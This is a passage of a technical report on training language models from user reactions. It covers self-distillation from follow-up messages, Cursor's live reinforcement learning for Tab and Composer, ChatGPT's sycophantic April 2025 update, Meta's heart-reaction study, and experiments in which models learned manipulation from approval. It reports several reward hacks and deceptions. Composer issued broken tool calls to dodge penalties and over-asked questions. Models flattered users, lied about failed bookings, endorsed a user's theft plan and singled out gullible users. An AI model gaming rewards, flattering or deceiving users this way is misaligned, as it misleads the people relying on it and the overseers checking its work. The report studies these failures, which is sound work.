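4. The model does not write a new answer. It goes through the old one and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the follow-up move towards those with it.

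For each token y_i of the old answer, the method computes

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i).

Here *x* is the conversation up to the request, *o* is the follow-up, y_<i is the tokens already written, and π is the probability the model gives to the next token. A_i is positive when including the follow-up makes the token more likely, and training then reinforces that token, whereas a negative A_i leads training to make it less likely.

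The paper illustrates this with a user who asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
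| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the model should have stopped. The words after it get almost none, because they follow naturally once the comma is there. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

The full training loss compares all the tokens the model could have written at each point. Suppose that after "YES" the model originally gives a probability of 0.50 to the comma, 0.40 to stopping and 0.10 to everything else. With the complaint in view, these become 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02. The loss at this point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities *p* is from another set *q*:

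Σ p log(p/q) = 0.50 log(0.50/0.05) + 0.40 log(0.40/0.93) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.02) ≈ 0.97.

If an update changes the original probabilities to 0.40, 0.52 and 0.08, the loss falls to about 0.64. The hindsight probabilities stay fixed during the update, so the model can't reduce the loss by ignoring the complaint. The next time someone asks a yes-or-no question, the model is more likely to stop after one word, even without a complaint.

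An irrelevant follow-up should have little effect. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email to a colleague and then writes, "What is 27*4?" The second message barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

### Results of self-distillation

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for containing feedback. In a separate run, they used 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The original answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the data was off-policy.

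| Test | Before training | Conversations selected for feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every test when the conversations contain feedback. With random conversations, most shrink or disappear. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval (from 37.9 to 46.1) but lost 1.2 points in mathematics and coding. When the researchers trained it only to imitate GPT's old answers, its AlpacaEval score dropped to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying them.

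The effects on personal style were far larger. A simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries reacted to each answer from Qwen3-4B, and the model kept updating during the conversations. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. These results matched or beat those of the original model when its instructions included the user's preferences.

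When the simulated user switched to preferring the opposite style after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, without losing the earlier ones.

These experiments used simulated users instructed to react only to their stated preferences, and a judge instructed to ignore factual correctness. The results therefore show that a model can quickly pick up a style without forgetting it, but not that its answers stay accurate. The paper acknowledges that the method also can't tell a harmless preference from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

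Li and colleagues tested self-distillation on a benchmark with simulated feedback and found little benefit. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6, and Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7. Their own method applies self-distillation only to corrections. A second adapter learns when an optional refinement suits a new request, and otherwise leaves the answer unchanged. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 55.9 and Ministral3-14B scored 53.2. Li and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, but the result fits their finding that most feedback should not change a model's behaviour for everyone.

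The gains from real chats were smaller. Ministral3-14B improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and its knowledge score hardly changed. In a second round, the updated model answered new tasks and learned from new reactions. Its score rose again, but two rounds with simulated users are weak evidence about long-term use. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) similarly reports gains from real conversations and predicts larger ones from learning during live use, but its experiments used a fixed set of chats.

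### Turning complaints into pairs of answers

Shi and colleagues used WildChat in a more conventional way. For each conversation that contained feedback, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, for example "concise and direct answers", and then wrote a new answer with that summary as an instruction. This produced 20,281 pairs, each containing the answer that had drawn the complaint and its replacement, and models learned to prefer the replacement. Because some users wanted explicit or otherwise harmful content, the researchers also instructed GPT-4 to keep its answers safe.

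The WildFeedback paper compares its dataset with UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which GPT-4, rather than users, judges which of several answers is best. To make the comparison fair, GPT-4 wrote new answers for both datasets. Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, scored 24.3% on AlpacaEval before training, 32.5% after training on UltraFeedback and 34.9% after training on WildFeedback. Llama 3 showed a similar pattern. Qwen 2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback (40.6% against 39.4%), but did better with WildFeedback when it wrote the training answers itself. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without real users, whose feedback usually added a few points at most.

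General benchmarks may miss part of the benefit. On requests from WildChat users who had complained, the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback beat the one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8%. When the GPT-4 judge also received a summary of what users had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. This supports the argument that judges undervalue training on user feedback when they can't see what users wanted. However, similar summaries had guided the answers in the training data, so a judge given one would naturally favour the model trained on those answers.

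Feedback from chats can also train a reward model. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models with four and eight billion weights, trained on real conversations, outperformed conventional ones with 70 billion.

### Whose conversations these are

People who used WildChat's free service knew that they were giving their chat logs in exchange for access. Users of commercial chatbots more often share theirs by default. In 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off, and Google had a similar arrangement for its Gemini app. Anthropic had not trained on ordinary Claude chats without permission, but in August 2025 it announced that it would use new chats from personal accounts unless users declined. The switch allowing this was already set to "on" in the notice. All three companies excluded business customers' data by default.

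A default of this kind collects far more data than asking people to opt in, but leaving it unchanged is weak evidence of consent, since many people never open the settings. It also underrepresents people with more reason to opt out, such as those who discuss confidential work. Suppose that 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users do so. If 60% of them opt out and only 10% of the others do, 80 of the 200 remain alongside 720 of the others. Their share of the training data falls from 20% to 10%, so the model gets less practice on their problems. Excluding business accounts has a similar effect.

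Opting out adds to a bias that exists even when everyone shares their chats. Shi and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 WildChat conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5,447, and warn that their dataset may underrepresent satisfied users. A company could give extra weight to groups with few remaining chats, but within those groups, the people who still share their chats may differ from those who opted out. A doctor who shares every conversation probably asks the chatbot about patients less often than one who opts out.

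## A coding assistant updated several times a day: Cursor

The chat logs in those experiments were months or years old by the time a model learned from them. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has retrained models on its users' reactions within hours. It became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but its own accounts of this work all use the old name. Programmers constantly have to accept, reject or rewrite the code an assistant offers, so Cursor gets a lot of implicit feedback without asking for ratings.

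### Deciding when to suggest an edit

Cursor first trained a model this way for Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The model runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and the editor displays its prediction if the model's confidence is high enough. The user presses the Tab key to accept it. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described the training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

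A wrong suggestion distracts the user, and sometimes even a perfect model could not predict the user's next action. In those cases Tab should show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had handled this with a separate filter. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to hold back, so they built that decision into the reward.

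In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by not showing the second. For any threshold *t*, a reward of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one gives an expected reward of *p* − *t*. A company that wanted fewer interruptions could set *t* at 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

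The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 25 and reject 54 instead of 75. Users would thus have got about as much useful code as before with fewer interruptions. That was the aim, but it doesn't show that the model had become any better at predicting edits.

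Acceptance also depends on who uses the editor. Cursor describes a study of tens of thousands of its users in which junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, and senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents, which carry out whole tasks. An influx of beginners could therefore raise Tab's acceptance rate without any change to the model. Randomly assigning users to the two versions would have ruled this out, but Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain do not say whether they did so.

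### Why the data must come from the current model

Tab learns by policy gradient, the method that also trained the CerealBar agent. Each update to the weights is an average over many actions, and it is exact only if the current model took those actions. After each update, all the data collected so far come from an earlier model.

Suhr and Artzi corrected for this by giving less weight to old actions that the new agent was unlikely to take. They paid their players, so they had to get as much as possible out of every game. Cursor has more data than it needs, so it can discard the old data and collect new data. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and gather enough reactions for the next update.

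Even with fresh data, if the model stops making suggestions in some situation, it gets no evidence that users would now accept them. Policy gradient methods deal with this by keeping some randomness in the model's choices. The drawback is that users occasionally see a suggestion that the model predicts they will reject.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In October 2025, Cursor released Composer, an agent that carries out requests such as "fix the login page" by reading files, editing them and running commands, often over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they had extended Tab's method to the agent.

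Developers usually train coding agents in simulated coding environments. This works well because one computer can imitate another almost exactly, but nobody can imitate the person at the keyboard nearly as well. A second model can play the user, but it brings errors of its own. The comparison by Li and colleagues, in which simulated users gave usable feedback almost twice as often as real ones, suggests how large those errors can be. Learning from real users avoids the problem. Each cycle has five steps:

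1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights, with no separate adapter.
4. Engineers run a set of tests to check that the new version has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the version to people who use its Auto setting, which chooses a model for them.

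The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Most users react within an hour of receiving an edit, which leaves time for training and testing.

The short cycle keeps the data entirely or almost entirely on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy even then, and that they need large batches to make progress. They add that older data would make training more likely to push some behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose users complain less when the agent's explanations are fairly short. A model that trains repeatedly on the same batch will keep shortening them, because the batch contains no one-line explanations and so none of the complaints they would provoke. If the model instead takes one small training step before going back to users, the next batch shows whether the explanations are already too short.

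The tests in step four include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' real coding sessions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) states that the median CursorBench task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. The requests in CursorBench are also much shorter and vaguer, as real requests tend to be. Cursor's engineers also judge whether solutions to such tasks are correct, so CursorBench can detect failures that users overlook.

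A check before each release can still miss a slow decline. At one release every five hours, a month has 144 releases. If each one lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, a test of a few hundred tasks would not detect any single drop, but the month's total would be more than 14 points. Comparing every version with a fixed starting point, as ContinualDrive does for self-driving cars, would reveal the decline. Jackson and colleagues mention the risk that an update is worse than the version before it, but they don't mention comparing updates with any fixed version.

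### What the A/B test measured

Jackson and colleagues report one A/B test of Composer 1.5, again among users of Auto.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that remain in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

All three improved. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how long the test ran, how many people took part, the margin of error, or how many updates separated the two versions. They also give no measure of whether the code was correct. CursorBench scores for both versions would have helped, and the engineers presumably have them, since they run the benchmark before each release.

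Cursor doesn't specify whether the changes are relative, but they probably are. If 10% of requests to the old version drew a dissatisfied follow-up, the new figure would be about 9.7%, or three fewer complaints per thousand requests. A test would need roughly 150,000 requests in each group to detect such a small difference reliably. Cursor is busy enough that it can probably collect that many quickly, so the improvement may well be real.

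Learning from users improved Composer about as much as a better search tool had improved Cursor's agent in an earlier test. In November 2025, Cursor compared two groups of users whose agents ran on the same model. One group's agent had semantic search, which finds code by its meaning, and the other's could only search for exact text. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software engineers, in codebases with at least 1,000 files, users kept 2.6% more of the agent's code when it had semantic search, and users without the tool sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-ups.

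The search tool had a much larger effect in a test with known answers, raising Composer's accuracy at finding information in a codebase by about 24%. Measures from live use change so little partly because many requests do not depend on the skill that improved. Despite its modest figures, Composer could therefore have become substantially better at some kinds of work, or substantially worse at others.

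Code can also stay in a codebase for the wrong reasons. Cursor's main measure of whether code stays is the Keep Rate, the fraction of an agent's changes that remain after fixed intervals. For example, an agent might write a rule that should charge a late fee after 30 days but charges it on day 30. If the programmer glances at the code and keeps it, it counts as a success for as long as nobody notices the bug. Correct code counts as a failure if it is removed because the customer cancels the feature. Cancelled features should affect both versions in an A/B test equally, so they shouldn't bias the comparison. Hidden bugs may affect the versions unequally, because training on what users keep rewards code that looks right, whether or not it is.

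Another problem is that the measure counts only edits the agent made. If an agent skips difficult edits, a larger share of the edits it makes will survive, and it will probably finish sooner. Jackson and colleagues do not compare the number of edits in the two groups, although they found at another point in training that Composer was avoiding risky edits. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is harder to explain this way, since most people who ask for an edit and don't get one will complain.

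Independent research also suggests treating approval and correctness as separate measures. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared people's ratings of coding agents with results on seven coding benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the benchmarks, but people preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven groups of tasks. Benchmarks are imperfect too, and people may have had good reasons for their preference. Still, an agent can improve on one measure without improving on the other. In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT after users liked it in an A/B test.

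### Two ways to escape a bad reward

Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing the work better, which is called reward hacking. The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor's engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, probably because it looked like a technical fault. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it was never penalized for failing them.

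Ordinary training is enough to produce these calls, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1, and that Composer has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to 1, so the alternatives become more likely. The engineers threw away the examples with broken calls, so training never directly made those calls less likely, and they could become steadily more common without ever earning a reward.

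The engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. If a broken call now scores −1 in the invented example, an honest attempt at −0.6 is the better choice.

The second case was less obviously a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, but the reward did not penalise Composer for code it did not write, so it learned to respond to risky requests with a clarifying question. A good programmer often does the same, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. The engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

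Cursor does not describe how it changed the reward, but the change had to make the model ask questions less readily. Suppose a successful edit scores +1, a failed edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with success probability *p* then has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, so the model should ask whenever *p* is below 50%. A penalty of 0.3 for each question lowers that threshold to 35%. A fixed penalty is still crude, because it discourages a question that saves a day's work as much as one that wastes a minute. A better reward would also depend on whether the answer changed what the agent did next.

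Both hacks exploited the option of doing nothing, which Tab's reward encourages. A reward of 0 for inaction suits Tab because its users haven't asked for anything and can carry on typing. Composer's users are waiting for a result they requested, so doing nothing fails them, but Composer's reward didn't penalize it.

### Do real users make hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live use increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that live use also makes hacks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

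Some hacks only work in artificial tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a codebase and the model must write it again. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode (the compiled form of a Java program) to reconstruct a third-party API. When a user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted version for the model to recover.

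But neither of Cursor's two live examples shows users exposing a hack. Cursor found the flood of clarifying questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the broken tool calls. Users were presumably annoyed in both cases, but the reward did not reflect that. Engineers had to notice the problem, work out its cause and rewrite the reward, as they would have in a simulation.

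Cursor also catches hacks in simulated training. It found both the cache file and the bytecode trick with AI agents that monitor the training. While training Composer 2 in simulation, the engineers saw the model begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or use only the terminal and none of its other tools. *Composer 2 Technical Report* says they watched for such habits and added rewards to correct them when necessary. In both settings, people found hacks by examining behaviour that the reward didn't measure.

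Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition produces a better model. That is correct, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want, so their argument assumes there is no reward hacking.

Users can only report problems they notice. They will notice an agent that keeps asking questions, and Cursor can find their complaints in the data. But a programmer who keeps faulty code because it looks plausible doesn't complain, and the reward goes up. Simulated training has an advantage here, because automatic tests can run the code and reject it. With live learning, a reward hack can also reach customers before anyone finds it. It makes sense to use both, as Cursor does when it combines CursorBench with measures from live use. Those tests protect users only if a drop in correctness can block a release even when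 the live measures look good.

### After March 2026

Cursor says little in its later announcements about learning from live reactions. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, also from March 2026, engineers first trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on more code. They then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code. The resulting model scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. The engineers again tried to keep the data close to on-policy, and updated the model's weights partway through tasks. But the report's main text describes no rewards from live users, and Cursor has published no comparable correctness gain from the five-hour cycle.

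Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. It also used self-distillation, much like the method that learns from users' follow-up messages, but with guidance from Cursor's training system instead of a user. For example, when the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the system inserted a hint listing the available tools and corrected the model for that one turn. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an outside summary, likewise describes reinforcement learning in a simulated environment.

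SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and the models that succeeded Composer are called Grok. Users' behaviour still contributes to them, but in a more conventional way. Grok 4.5, from July, trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data that recorded how developers worked with agents. Because these interactions were stored, the model could learn from them how such work usually goes, but not how users would react to its own mistakes. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, describes training on examples written by Grok 4.5 and on a wide range of agent tasks. For Grok 4.7, in September, Cursor reports a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours. Neither account mentions updates from live use. By November, the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer.

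Cursor may have continued the five-hour cycle without announcing it, but the move to longer tasks would make the cycle harder to run. In March, Jackson and colleagues expected that agents would work in the background for hours, and that feedback would become rarer but clearer because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Suppose an agent starts a job at noon and finishes at six, and the user reviews the result at nine the next morning. With a release every five hours, Cursor would have released four newer versions of the model by then, and the feedback would no longer be on-policy.

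## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the thumbs-up signal

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. It partly blamed a new reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A chatbot's flattery can keep pleasing people indefinitely, whereas faulty code tends to fail eventually when somebody runs it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of the update to GPT-4o, the model most people got by default. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they reduced the problem without retraining by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which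 took about a day.

OpenAI's first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's users at about 500 million a week. Some of the flattery was silly. When a user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot said the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. But the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions.

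### How a small weight can reverse a preference

OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in a single model. They first train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer the model writes. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the final model behaves.

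The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not said what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal had, so the following numbers are invented.

A user plans to put all their savings into a café and asks for an opinion. One possible reply is candid about the risks and suggests a market stall first. The other calls the plan inspired. A primary reward *P* favours the candid reply, and a thumbs reward *T* favours the flattering one. Training uses the total

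R = (1 − w)P + wT,

where *w* is the weight on thumbs.

| Reply | P | T | Total at w = 0.25 | Total at w = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.690 |

The candid reply scores higher at a weight of 0.25, but at 0.30 the flattering reply scores higher by 0.01. The ranking reverses where the two totals are equal, at w = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50), or about 0.29. Training repeats such comparisons over many conversations, so even a small advantage, if consistent, can change a model's whole manner.

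The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose that *w* stays at 0.25 but a second change, such as better memory of the user's circumstances, makes the flattering reply seem more helpful and raises its *P* to 0.65. Without the thumbs reward, the candid reply still scores higher, 0.80 to 0.65, but with both changes the flattering reply does, 0.7125 to 0.700. OpenAI's engineers had tested their changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness one by one, and each had looked beneficial.

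Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* classifies the result as reward hacking, the same fault that led Cursor's agent to avoid risky edits. OpenAI wrote in its post that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, and employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries much the same explanation.

The thumbs reward can't be the full explanation, though, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying, and OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI describes the thumbs reward as new in the April update. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that this seemed to be its first such use, since the company had been collecting the clicks for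 years. The March version's flattery must therefore have come from something else, perhaps from paid raters, who can also prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. Retraining the April update without the thumbs reward would have shown how much that reward contributed, but OpenAI's post describes no such experiment.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check, including offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The offline results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec included guidance against it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release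 process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The safety tests could block a release, but they mainly covered harm done by malicious users. A chatbot can also talk a user with no bad intent into a rash decision, in a conversation that may contain nothing forbidden.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new model's answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its A/B tests, among other measures, and it had trained this model to get thumbs-up ratings, so the model could be expected to do well on that measure whether or not its answers had improved.

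How often users return is a more independent measure, but it has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this does not show that heavy use harms anyone. It does mean a company can't take frequent return visits as proof that its product is doing people good.

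Averages also hide rare cases. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, too few to move any average, even if the new model affected all of them badly.

The last check, in which experienced staff talk to the model before a release and judge how it behaves, came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check", and some of the staff said the update felt slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

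OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the episode. The testers were right, but one case can't show how often such unease is justified, and a company that always deferred to it would probably hold back some good updates. OpenAI could instead have investigated by grading a few hundred conversations for flattery, which would probably have shown whether the testers were right.

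### What happened when Meta raised the weight

Meta has published the kind of figures that OpenAI left out. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight given to users' "love" reactions (hearts). They fixed the weights of the helpfulness and safety rewards at 0.7 and 0.3.

The reward model for hearts was trained on a million replies, 10% of which had received hearts. Its average score predicted the change in hearts during live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This link was slightly weaker for thumbs-up.

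They then assigned users at random to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means only about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the same person may have written many of them.

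The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. People were rewarding the conversation, but the model could raise its reward by saying goodbye. When hearts had the highest weight in training, it sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. ChatGPT's update had erred the other way, by trying to keep people talking, so the direction in which approval distorts a model depends on when and why people click.

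Han and colleagues also found that their heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. They considered the lower weight a healthy balance and saw no repetitive farewells at that weight. For future work, they suggest replacing the weighted sum with a condition, so that hearts count only when a reply scores well for helpfulness. In the café example, requiring *P* to be at least 0.75 would exclude the flattering reply however large the weight on thumbs. This only works if the primary reward scores flattery low, so the reply would pass if memory or some other change raised its *P* to 0.75.

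### When approval is the only reward

In November 2024, five months before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained on users' approval with nothing to balance it. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, is the source of the finding that a model can learn to behave harmfully with only the 2% of users who reward that behavior. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these with KTO, one of the methods from the tangram game, and then collected new conversations with the updated model.

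They tried this in four settings:

- **Therapy.** A user describes a problem such as gambling or violent urges, and rewards replies that support the behaviour.
- **Booking.** The assistant tries to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and dislikes hearing about it.
- **Advice.** A user wonders whether to try something harmful. Users who go ahead have a good experience at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
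- **Politics.** A user asks a loaded question and rewards agreement.

The original model had been through safety training and almost always behaved acceptably, with occasional exceptions in the advice setting. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or asked whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks. In one therapy conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicine from work and sell it for gambling money. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

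The model could identify users who would reward harm even without a profile describing them as gullible. In another experiment, these users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, and the model learned to rely on the colour. When the opening messages were identical, it had to use the conversation itself to tell users apart, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who would reward this and in 20% of conversations with the rest. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually because a model usually has no information about the person who will grade it, whereas a chatbot with a memory of its users has a great deal. OpenAI found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

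Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but in the therapy setting this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Second, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tested four versions of this filter, which often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this subtler tactic, even though it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

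Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem either. On two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harm, the scores did not change at all. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores on these tests but did not make them much safer in the therapy conversations.

The study can't show how common the danger is among real people. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. Unlike OpenAI's and Meta's models, theirs also had no competing reward for honesty or helpfulness.

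### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some updates before release;
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
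- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

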